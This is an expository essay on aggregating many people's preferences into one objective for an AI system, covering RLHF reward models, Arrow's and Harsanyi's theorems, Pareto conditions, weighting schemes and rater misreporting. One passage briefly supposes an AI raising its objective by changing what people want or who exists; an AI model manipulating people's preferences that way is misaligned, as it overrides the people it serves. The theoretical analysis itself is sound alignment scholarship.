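# Aggregating many people's preferences into a target for AI alignment

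## The problem of one objective for many people

Preference aggregation combines many people's differing rankings of options into a single ranking. Condorcet and Borda studied it for elections in the 1780s, and economists took it up again for public policy around 1950. AI developers now face it too, because an AI system acts on one objective but may serve many people who disagree about what they want and what is true.

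Suppose a user tells an assistant built on a language model that a mild headache has lasted three days, and asks what to do. The assistant could give plain advice (rest, water, a painkiller), a bare referral to a doctor, or a mixed answer with both the advice and a list of warning signs that call for a doctor. The developer shows these answers to two raters, people whose judgements it uses to set the AI's objective. Ana likes the plain advice best, then the mixed answer, then the referral. Ben ranks them in the reverse order. The developer will train the assistant to raise a single score, which can give each answer only one value.

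The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. From many such picks, the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score, so that differences in score match the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater picks answer y over answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), so an answer that scores one point higher is picked 73% of the time, and two answers with equal scores are picked equally often. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the model's probability of giving each possible answer, to raise the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with.

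If Ana and Ben are the only raters, they disagree on every pair of answers, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score. Equal scores provide no basis for changing the policy in training, even if both raters would have been fairly content with the mixed answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people want different things, fitting the reward model in effect combines their preferences by a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

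### The target, the learning and the people asked

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They ask which humans judge the outputs, what criteria these people use, how developers combine the judgements, and how the judgements relate to what people actually prefer. They argue that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has the tools to answer these questions. They expect that using it would make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and would improve its answers on matters of fact because diverse judges are less likely to miss something important.

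A developer can go wrong in three distinct ways. It may choose the wrong alignment target, meaning the wrong ranking of outcomes or policies for the AI to act on. It may choose the right target but learn it badly. Or it may collect preferences from the wrong people.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a developer chooses a sound target but learns the wrong score because a rater misreports. One rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10, and two others think it deserves a 6. Suppose the right score is the average, 5. If the first rater suspects what the others will say and reports a 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that rater wanted. Using the median would prevent this, since it stays at 6 either way, but the median is a different target.

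Developers have recruited raters largely through crowdwork platforms and contractors, which falls far short of consulting everyone an AI affects. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count all affected people as stakeholders, including the general public. They would give these people a say well before the rating stage, starting with whether the system should be built at all. They observe that a small number of decision-makers now settle most of these matters centrally.

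The argument has to start with the target. Without some account of which objective would be right for a given group, we can't judge whether a reward model is accurate or a panel of raters is well chosen. This is also the question where economists and philosophers can help most, because they had been working on it for decades before anyone trained a language model.

Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for separate groups instead of giving one system a single objective. That would help with Ana and Ben if each only cared about the answers to their own questions. It helps less with joint decisions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, mentions an assistant that plans a family's holiday, where everyone is going to the same place. A national government may also want a single system for all its citizens. Separate systems would also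 have to deal with one another, and Conitzer and colleagues warn that AIs with different goals may come into conflict. Separate systems therefore make the problem smaller, but some decisions will still need one objective.

### From rankings to utilities

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the most obvious way to make a group ranking, combining individual rankings, has a basic limit. With three or more options, no rule can do this for every possible set of individual rankings while respecting unanimity, deciding each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoiding a dictator whose strict preferences always win. Reasonable rules can also produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ballots over three candidates in which three established counting methods produce three different winners. Part of the problem is that a ranking contains so little information.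 Ana's and Ben's rankings are mirror images, and they don't show whether the mixed answer is nearly as good as each rater's favourite or nearly as bad as their least favourite. Arrow deliberately left out such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include utilities and assumptions about how far one person's can be compared with another's.

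A utility is a number that represents how a person ranks an option, and the standard way to find it is to have the person choose among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with known, agreed probabilities. Language models ordinarily produce answers this way, by picking at random from a distribution. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit, but it works equally well with answers. Ana's favourite answer, the plain advice, is assigned utility 1, and the referral is assigned 0. She then chooses between the mixed answer for certain and a lottery that gives the plain advice with probability p and the referral otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, the mixed answer has utility 0.6 for her. For Ben, the plain advice has utility 0 and the referral has utility 1. If he accepts the lottery in place of the mixed answer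 only when the probability of the referral is at least 0.9, the mixed answer has utility 0.9 for him.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of the plain advice or the mixed answer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 to Ana. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks all lotteries by expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing both lotteries with the same chance of a third must not reverse the person's preference between them. If the person prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third must be better than the second, and some other mixture must be worse.

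A person's choices among lotteries don't determine the unit or zero point of their utility scale. If Ana's utilities for three options are 1, 0.6 and 0, then 10, 6 and 0 describe her preferences equally well, as do 13, 9 and 3. For one person, the choice of scale is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it matters when adding two people's utilities.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Ana + Ben | Ana in units ten times smaller, + Ben |
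|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Mixed answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Referral | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed answer has the highest sum on the first pair of scales and the plain advice has the highest on the second, although neither person's preferences have changed. Whoever adds the utilities has to choose weights, which set how much a unit of Ana's scale counts against a unit of Ben's. The planner is whatever ranks options on the group's behalf, which here is the AI's objective. A planner that uses a weighted sum maximises W = a × (Ana's utility) + b × (Ben's utility), where a and b are the weights. On the original scales, with weights that add up to 1, the mixed answer wins if Ana's weight is between about 0.14 and 0.69. The plain advice wins if her weight is above that range, and the referral wins if it is below.

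### States, acts and differing beliefs

So far we have treated the answers as outcomes. But Ana and Ben may really care about what happens to the user, which depends on whether the headache is harmless or the first sign of something serious, and no one in the conversation knows which it is. Each of these possibilities is a state, one way the world may be. An answer is then an act, which assigns an outcome to every state. Plain advice leads to recovery at home if the headache is harmless and to late treatment if it is serious. The referral leads to a doctor's visit in both states, which is unnecessary if the headache is harmless and timely if it is serious.

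Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare lotteries to roulette and acts to a horse race. A roulette wheel comes with probabilities that everyone can use, but each bettor on a horse race has to supply their own. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms behaves as if they assigned a definite probability to each state and ranked acts by the resulting expected utility. In this theory, called subjective expected utility, the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and, as before, the utilities up to a choice of unit and zero.

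Suppose now that Ana and Ben have identical tastes. Both give recovery at home a utility of 1, a visit to the doctor 0.8 whatever the doctor finds, and late treatment 0. Ana thinks the headache is harmless with probability 0.95, so plain advice has an expected utility of 0.95 for her, more than the referral's 0.8. Ben puts the probability at 0.7, so for him the expected utility of plain advice is only 0.7, and the referral is better. They pick opposite answers just as they did before, so a reward model fitted to their picks would be the same in both cases. But the sensible response differs, because data on how often such headaches turn out to be serious might end this disagreement, whereas no amount of data would reconcile two people who want different things from an assistant.

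### What unanimity requires

If any requirement applies to a planner whatever the group is like, it seems to be that the planner should follow the group's members where they all agree. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto, and it has three main forms.

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. Two versions of the mixed answer that differ by a comma should rank equally.
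- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the planner. A clear version of the mixed answer should beat a garbled one.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if in addition at least one person strictly prefers it, the planner strictly prefers it as well. If Ben wants the warning signs in order of urgency and Ana does not mind either way, Ben should get his wish.

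The strong form of the Pareto principle entails the other two. Weak Pareto alone gives no guidance in Ben's case because Ana has no strict preference. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem derives a weighted sum from the Pareto principle, and Pivato shows in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the form chosen determines whether a person's weight may be zero or even negative.

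The Pareto principle requires a planner to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. A planner that does the opposite can hardly claim to be ranking on their behalf. Arrow thought the principle "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". It also has practical consequences. Suppose the developer, unable to choose between Ana and Ben, lets the assistant toss a coin between the plain advice and the referral. On the utilities in the table, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them. The mixed answer is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.9 to Ben, so both prefer it, and the Pareto principle rules out the coin toss.

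Even so, Sen showed in 1970 that the principle can conflict with the idea that each person should have the final say on some private matters. In the Stanford chapter's version of his example, a prude and a libertine consider a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, only the libertine reads the book, yet both would prefer that only the prude read it. The conflict comes from preferences about other people's lives, and the chapter notes that people have many such preferences about AI, such as what it should be willing to show others.

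The Pareto principle also does not guarantee fairness. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose a planner divides $100 between Ana and Ben, each of whom wants as much as possible. Giving Ana all of it is Pareto optimal, because every other division gives her less. Similarly, a planner that adopts Ana's utilities as its whole objective satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, and one that gives her a weight of 0.999 and Ben 0.001 also satisfies strong Pareto. This is why Arrow needed a separate condition to rule out dictators. The Pareto principle settles choices in which nobody loses, but in most of the hard choices about an alignment target, someone does.

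It also matters when the planner looks for agreement. The ex-ante Pareto principle applies before the uncertainty is resolved. It requires the planner to prefer one act to another if everyone does, each by their own beliefs. Judging ex post means judging by the outcomes once the state is known. In the case where Ana and Ben share their tastes, they disagree ex ante about the plain advice and the referral, but they agree ex post in every state. If the headache was harmless, both think the plain advice was better, and if it was serious, both think the referral was. But a planner that judges ex post still has to choose before it knows the state, so it needs probabilities of its own. According to Mongin and Pivato, a planner can respect unanimity both ex ante and ex post when everyone shares the same probabilities, as with lotteries. Harsanyi proved his theorem for that setting.

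## Harsanyi's theorem and its use in alignment

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a planner meeting a few conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem has four premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. For n people this gives n utility functions, u1 to un.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function U of its own.
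- The planner and all the people use the same probabilities.
- The planner respects unanimity ex ante. Harsanyi's own version asked only for Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are fixed weights w1 to wn and a constant c such that, for every outcome,

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un + c

The constant adds the same amount to every option, so only the weights affect the ranking.

The second premise alone barely constrains U. U could be the utility of whoever is worst off, or it could depend on something nobody in the group cares about, such as whether an answer rhymes. The Pareto principle excludes these possibilities once it applies to lotteries as well as sure outcomes. The third premise is often left unstated. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) points out that the theorem assumes it implicitly, because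 a lottery comes with probabilities that everyone accepts.

### The proof

The example of Ana and Ben can show why the planner has to add their utilities if we include a fourth outcome, an empty reply. Suppose Ana thinks it is as bad as the referral and Ben thinks it is as bad as the plain advice, so both give it a utility of 0.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
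| Plain advice | 1 | 0 | w1 |
| Referral | 0 | 1 | w2 |
| Mixed answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | ? |

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the planner can also assign the empty reply a utility of 0. Its utilities for the plain advice and the referral, w1 and w2, can be any numbers. According to the theorem, these two numbers determine its utility for the mixed answer.

The planner's utility for the mixed answer can be found by comparing two lotteries. The first is a fair coin toss between the mixed answer and the empty reply. The second gives the plain advice with probability 0.3, the referral with probability 0.45 and the empty reply otherwise. Both lotteries are worth 0.3 to Ana and 0.45 to Ben, so both people are indifferent between them and the planner must be too. The first is worth 0.5 × U(mixed answer) to the planner, and the second is worth 0.3 × w1 + 0.45 × w2. Setting these equal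 gives U(mixed answer) = 0.6 × w1 + 0.9 × w2, which is Ana's utility for the mixed answer times w1 plus Ben's times w2.

The general proof takes two steps. First, if each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is the planner. The planner's utility for a lottery is therefore some function F of the list of people's expected utilities, so whether an answer rhymes, for example, can matter only by changing those utilities.

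Second, take any two lotteries, with lists x and y, and mix them with probabilities p and 1 − p. Each person's expected utility for the mixture is p times the first value plus 1 − p times the second. The planner maximises expected utility too, so the same holds for its own values:

F(p·x + (1 − p)·y) = p·F(x) + (1 − p)·F(y)

The graph of a function with this property can't curve. It is a straight line with one person and a plane with two, and the formula for a plane is a weighted sum plus a constant.

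The worked example relied on outcomes that give one person 1 and the other 0, and real groups may not have such outcomes. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof also assumed that people's outcomes can be recombined freely, which he made explicit only in 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) says the original proof contained a mistake, which prompted various later proofs.

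The theorem is true without the extra assumption. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof for any finite set of outcomes. Each utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the planner's list is not a weighted sum of the people's lists plus a constant, then it has a nonzero part v at right angles to the people's lists and to every constant list. Starting from the lottery in which every outcome is equally likely, we can change the probabilities slightly in proportion to v. The changes add up to zero, so the result is still a lottery. Each person's expected utility stays the same, but the planner's changes because its list contains v. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so the planner's list must be a weighted sum of the people's lists plus a constant.

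Harsanyi's result still holds approximately for a planner that violates the Pareto principle only slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relaxes Pareto indifference to allow violations up to a fixed bound, and proves that a planner satisfies the relaxed condition if and only if its utility function is approximately a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

### Signs and uniqueness of the weights

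Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights. Hänni notes that a planner minimising the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy it, since that planner is also indifferent whenever everyone is. Pitis deliberately uses Pareto indifference so that the aggregate can go against a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent.

Stronger Pareto conditions rule out planners that work against people's preferences. Hänni proves that if the planner must rank one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does, we can choose weights with none of them negative. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

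Weak Pareto applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, but it still yields weights that are zero or positive, with at least one positive, as long as there is some pair of options that everyone strictly ranks the same way. Suppose an AI adds up Ana's and Ben's utilities but also gives a bonus of 0.01 for formal wording, which neither of them cares about. It must choose between a formal answer and an informal one that is better for each of them by 0.001. Both people prefer the informal answer, but the AI scores it 0.008 lower and picks the formal one, which violates weak Pareto. With a smaller bonus, a smaller improvement would produce the same violation, and a small enough chance of something everyone wants can always provide that improvement. Weak Pareto therefore rules out any AI preference between options when everyone is indifferent between them, which is Pareto indifference.

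The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if the utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that no person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. D'Aspremont and Mongin state this condition in terms of choices, requiring that for each person there be two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. If a third rater, Cleo, has exactly Ana's utilities, a planner that gives their shared tastes a total weight of 0.4 could be giving each woman 0.2, Ana 0.4 and Cleo 0, or Ana 0.5 and Cleo −0.1. All of these produce the same ranking. When the utilities are dependent, the results about signs therefore guarantee only that suitable weights exist.

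This ambiguity doesn't affect what the planner does, but it means we can't always tell from an AI's objective how much each person counts. For instance, with only three possible answers, at most two raters can have independent utilities.

The theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences. If Ana's tastes change, the premises guarantee that some weighted sum represents the planner's new ranking, but they don't require her weight to stay the same. D'Aspremont and Mongin report this as one of Amartya Sen's main objections to treating the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act maximises the sum of well-being. A rule whose weights depend on the utilities it adds is not utilitarian. D'Aspremont and Mongin answer the objection by adding conditions that link the planner's rankings across different sets of utility functions.

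### A choice on which everyone agrees

Lottery L gives Ana and Ben utilities of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Option M gives them (1.5, 1.5) for sure. Each person's expected utility is 2 from L and 1.5 from M, so both prefer L. Four possible planners evaluate the options as follows.

| What the planner maximises | L | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | 4 | 3 | L |
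| Expected minimum of the two utilities | 0 | 1.5 | M |
| Expected sum of their square roots | 2 | about 2.45 | M |
| Minimum of the two expected utilities | 2 | 1.5 | L |

The expected-minimum planner evaluates outcomes after the coin has landed. Someone will have 0, so it gives L no value. The square-root planner is less extreme but still gives less weight to a gain when the person already has more. Both planners maximise expected utility, but they violate the Pareto principle because they choose M when both people prefer L.

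The example depends on the numbers being utilities rather than, say, dollars. If they were dollars and each person's utility were the square root of their money, L would be worth 1 to each of them and M about 1.22. Both would then choose M, and so would a planner that added utilities. The utilities already include each person's caution about risk, so the square-root planner adds more caution than either of them wants.

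Pitis connects this with a family of rules that raise each person's utility to some power before adding. Machine learning papers sometimes cite these rules, which come from a theorem about rankings that doesn't require the numbers to be expected utilities. If both the individual and the combined values must work as expected utilities, the power has to be 1.

The planner that maximises the minimum of the two expected utilities chooses L, and it will never choose an option that everyone thinks is worse. But it violates the premise that the planner maximises expected utility. It values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 0 each, but values a coin toss between them at 2, and a planner that maximises expected utility can't value a lottery above all its possible outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair planner might reasonably do so.

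The expected-minimum planner, by contrast, conflicts with a step in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof. Suppose a new lottery gives (4, 4) or (0, 0) with equal chances. Each person still has an even chance of 4, so each is indifferent between this lottery and L, and Pareto indifference requires the planner to be indifferent too. But the expected-minimum planner values the new lottery at 2 and L at 0, because Ana and Ben always get the same utility in the new lottery, while in L one of them always gets 4 and the other 0. Someone who prefers the new lottery for that reason has to give up either the Pareto principle or the claim that the listed utilities capture everything the two people care about.

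### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for adding utilities, first published in 1953, which doesn't start from unanimity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that it identifies moral judgement with the preferences of a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, including that person's tastes. With two people, the observer has a fifty-fifty chance of being Ana or Ben, and so ranks outcomes by the average of their utilities, measured on the observer's own scale. If that scale matches the numbers above, the observer values (4, 0) for sure at 2 and prefers it to M, although Ben does not. The aggregation theorem alone could not settle that choice, since it depends on the weights. The observer can settle it by comparing life as Ana with life as Ben, a comparison the theorem's premises don't require. John Rawls later made a similar thought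 experiment famous, but he barred the observer from using probabilities and required a choice that makes the worst position as good as possible.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe a third argument, which Marcus Fleming developed in 1952 and Harsanyi adopted. It uses no probabilities. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, the situation of everyone else is irrelevant to which is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, moral value is again a sum of utilities, but the argument derives these utilities from the planner's judgements about which gains to different people are equally good, so they need not match the utilities that people reveal by choosing among lotteries. For example, the square-root planner satisfies this premise but does not meet the conditions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

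### From the theorem to an AI's objective

Since at least 2013, writers on AI safety have used the aggregation theorem to argue that an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The argument assumes that the AI and the people it serves should all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, because these are widely accepted as conditions of rationality. It also assumes that the AI should prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options for which everyone prefers the same one. If an AI maximises the expected value of anything else, there is some possible choice in which it will take an option that everyone considers worse than an alternative.

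The warning applies to a designer who wants to add a term for equality to the AI's utility function, because in choices like the one between L and M that term would override everyone's preferences. But the warning covers only AIs that maximise expected utility. A designer who would rather have the AI maximise the lowest of people's expected utilities can accept unanimity and give up the second premise. The force of the warning therefore depends largely on how strong the case is for holding an AI to that premise.

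The theorem also shows only that a bad choice exists. An AI with a small bonus for equality might rarely or never face a case where the bonus makes it choose against everyone's preferences, and a designer could decide that the risk is worth taking. The loss may also be small, as in the example with formal wording, where each person loses 0.001.

Harsanyi's argument takes the group and its preferences as given, but an AI may be able to change what people want or affect who exists. The AI might then raise the weighted sum by making people easier to satisfy, and the premises don't forbid this. The argument also ignores what people would have had without the AI. Suppose two groups want control of the same territory, and each would have a 30% chance of winning it in a fight. An AI that weights the first group's utility even slightly more will give that group the territory for certain. The second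 group's chance falls from 30% to zero, so it has a strong reason to oppose the AI. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore conflict with a requirement that nobody end up worse off than without the AI, and the four premises include no such requirement.

Hänni lists an AI acting for a collection of humans among the theorem's possible applications, alongside a family, a country and the European Union, but warns that for many of the applications he lists it is far from clear how or whether the theorem applies. He suspects that some collectives may reasonably have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of any member. Harsanyi meant to exclude such preferences, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote his view that moral evaluation should leave out "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

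A developer might want an assistant to avoid deceiving users even when no one would mind. But if everyone is indifferent between an honest answer and a deceptive one, Pareto indifference requires the assistant to be indifferent too. The developer could reply that people do care about honesty and that their utility functions should reflect this. That would restore the weighted sum, but the utilities would then include people's views about how an AI ought to behave, as well as what is good for each of them. Hänni sees reasons to accept the Pareto condition only when preferences concern personal welfare, so the reply may weaken the case for the Pareto condition, which it was meant to save.

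### Adding utilities in reward models

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a new way of fitting a reward model so that it recovers the population's average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming for the average. Their version of the theorem adds the premise that social preferences treat all users symmetrically, which makes the weighted sum unweighted. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over sure outcomes, whereas those in the theorem are over lotteries.

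The difference matters because of where the utilities come from. Aouad and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, so their utilities reflect how often a user picks one answer over another. Suppose Ana picks the plain advice over the mixed answer 88% of the time, and the mixed answer over the referral 73% of the time. The gaps between her utilities are then about 2 and 1, which puts the mixed answer a third of the way up from the referral to the plain advice. When she chose among lotteries, she put it at 0.6. No consistency rule requires the two figures to agree, because one reflects how reliably she picks the same answer and the other reflects what risks she would accept. The unit also differs. A user who chooses more consistently has larger gaps and so counts for more in the average, even if the average treats all users symmetrically.

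Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities that represent people's preferences among lotteries. The next stage of training also requires such utilities, because a policy is a lottery over answers and training ranks policies by the average utility of their answers. This ranking tracks what users want from a policy only if the utilities correctly describe their preferences among lotteries. The theorem doesn't justify adding choice-based utilities, though someone could defend their average on other grounds or argue that the two scales are close enough in practice.

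The penalty for moving too far from the starting model causes a second mismatch. It does not average over outcomes the way an expected utility does, so the full training objective violates the theorem's second premise. It can also make the objective rank one policy above another when every user is indifferent between them. A developer can answer that the penalty is a safeguard for the learning process and not part of the alignment target. The theorem then applies to the target, but the trained model will maximise something slightly different.

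### Several reward functions

The same mathematics appears in reinforcement learning when an AI has several reward functions, which may represent several people or several goals, such as speed and safety. Each reward function gives a policy a score equal to the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. A designer needs a rule that turns these scores into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markovian reward function could produce that ranking. A reward function is Markovian if the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.

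Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can express a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. They present this as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem, with each possible course of events as an outcome. It needed its own proof because the number of possible courses of events may be infinite, and policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them. Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general with both of these changes, so the proof also relies on the structure of reinforcement learning problems.

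Skalse and Abate examine a rule that ranks policies by their lowest score, as in the last row of the table for L and M. Suppose one policy gives Ana and Ben scores of (4, 0), another gives (0, 4), and a third tosses a coin between them, for expected scores of (2, 2). The rule ranks the third policy above the other two. A single reward function can't do this, because it would have to give the third policy the average of the other two values. Skalse and Abate show that the only exception is when one reward's score is lowest or tied for lowest under every policy, so the others make no difference. They obtain similar results for a rule that puts one reward strictly ahead of another, and for a rule that counts how many scores reach a set threshold.

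Harsanyi took such results as a reason to add utilities. Skalse and Abate instead conclude that ordinary reward functions are too limited for many sensible tasks, and they outline specialised algorithms for some of those tasks. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading. Their result concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer cared only about the best policy, a single reward function could pick out any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They focus on the whole ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

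Pitis finds a further difficulty when the people or goals differ in patience. He states Harsanyi's theorem for policies and emphasises that the weights must be the same in every state. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only 10%. Adding the two values gives these totals:

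| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the agent faces the same totals and makes the same choice, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. The two goals could also belong to two different people. Pitis mentions a household robot serving a married couple, Alice and Bob, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally patient.

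His theorem shows that changing the weights won't fix this. He also requires dynamic consistency, meaning that the planner's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow. If each goal has a nonzero weight, the planner's discounting must then match that of both goals, which is impossible when they differ. A weighted sum can therefore serve people consistently with an ordinary reward function only if they all discount the future at the same rate. Pitis avoids the problem by letting the combined reward depend on the past, which takes one extra parameter per goal. In the example, the agent has to remember that it has already had its day of play.

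## Choosing the weights, and whether a sum is fair

Harsanyi's theorem requires a planner to add people's utilities but does not determine the weights. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that must run on one of three settings, x, y or z. Based on their choices among lotteries, Ana's utilities for the three settings are 10, 0 and 6, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 0.8. If the planner adds these numbers with equal weights, x wins with 10, against 6.8 for z and 1 for y.

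The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so Ana's 10 doesn't mean that she cares more about x than Ben does about y. Her choices show that z lies 60% of the way from her worst setting to her best, and Ben's show that it lies 80% of the way for him. But their choices can't show whether the whole distance from worst to best matters more to Ana or to Ben. That requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, and the weights must come from one or from a convention that replaces it.

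### Three ways to set the weights

A common convention is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Option z then wins with a total of 1.4, against 1 for each of the others. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism, and range voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 1, works the same way. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* lists six earlier derivations of the rule from axioms, which don't all share the same rationale. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), one derivation bases comparisons between people on an axiom of impartiality, while others don't require comparable utilities.

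Range scaling gives a user who hardly cares about the setting the same 0-to-1 range as a user whose job depends on it. Its result also depends on which options are on the list. If we add a fourth setting, w, worth 0 to Ana and −9 to Ben, nobody would propose choosing it, because both of them prefer x. But w makes Ben's range ten times as wide, so his scaled utilities for x, y and z become 0.9, 1 and 0.98, and x wins with 1.9 against 1.58 for z. When ranges are taken over all options, the person who most fears the worst option has the least say in the choice among the ordinary ones. *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a measure of inefficiency that prevents options like w from having this effect, because it takes each person's range over Pareto-optimal options only.

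Weights can be equal only relative to some unit, so giving everyone equal weight still requires choosing a unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) bases the unit on a common numeraire, something that everyone wants and that the planner counts as worth the same to each person. One candidate is a shift in probabilities that everyone welcomes. Ana and Ben, for example, both prefer z to a coin toss between x and y. Getting z instead of the toss takes Ana from 5 to 6 on her original scale and Ben from 0.5 to 0.8. If we treat these gains as equal, Ben's utilities for x, y and z become 0, 3.33 and 2.67, and x beats z by 10 to 8.67. With other numeraires, the paper arrives at the range-scaled sum or at a product of utilities.

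A third approach derives the weights from a bargain. John Nash's 1950 solution selects the option or lottery with the highest product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. The same choice maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain, so people who gain less count for more. If failing to agree means having no assistant, which each person considers as bad as their worst setting, Nash's solution selects z. If it means a coin toss between x and y, Ana would get half of her range without an agreement and z adds little, so the solution shifts in her favour.

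| How the planner sets the weights | Ana's weight on 0-to-1 scales, if Ben's is 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as first written down | 10 | x |
| The swap for z counts equally | 3 | x |
| Bargain, with a coin toss as the fallback | 2 | z, with a 6% chance of x |
| Bargain, with no assistant as the fallback | 1.33 | z |
| Full ranges count equally | 1 | z |

Unlike a sum with fixed weights, bargaining guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than they would be without an agreement. But it also builds existing power imbalances into the AI's objective. For example, if Ana could impose x whenever the talks failed, she would have no reason to accept anything else.

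### Incentives to misreport

So far Ana and Ben have been honest. If the planner adds raw numbers, Ben can multiply his by 100 and get y. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as a reason for putting everyone's numbers on a common scale, which stops anyone from outweighing the others by reporting huge numbers.

People can still lie about the options in the middle. Suppose Cleo joins the group, with scaled utilities of 1, 0 and 0.7. Range scaling now selects z, with a total of 2.1 against 2 for x. If Ana claims that z is worth only 0.4 to her, its total falls to 1.9 and she gets x. Ben can restore z by claiming that it is worth 1 to him, but by then the reports are weak evidence of how much anyone likes z.

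People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the other two rules. Under the common unit, with only Ana and Ben, Ben can report 0.6 for z instead of 0.8. The swap then seems to be worth only 0.1 to him, which inflates the rest of his scale, and the planner chooses z instead of x. In the bargain where the fallback is having no assistant, Ana can report 0.3 for z. She then gets x 29% of the time and z otherwise, which raises her true expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale from 0.6 to about 0.71.

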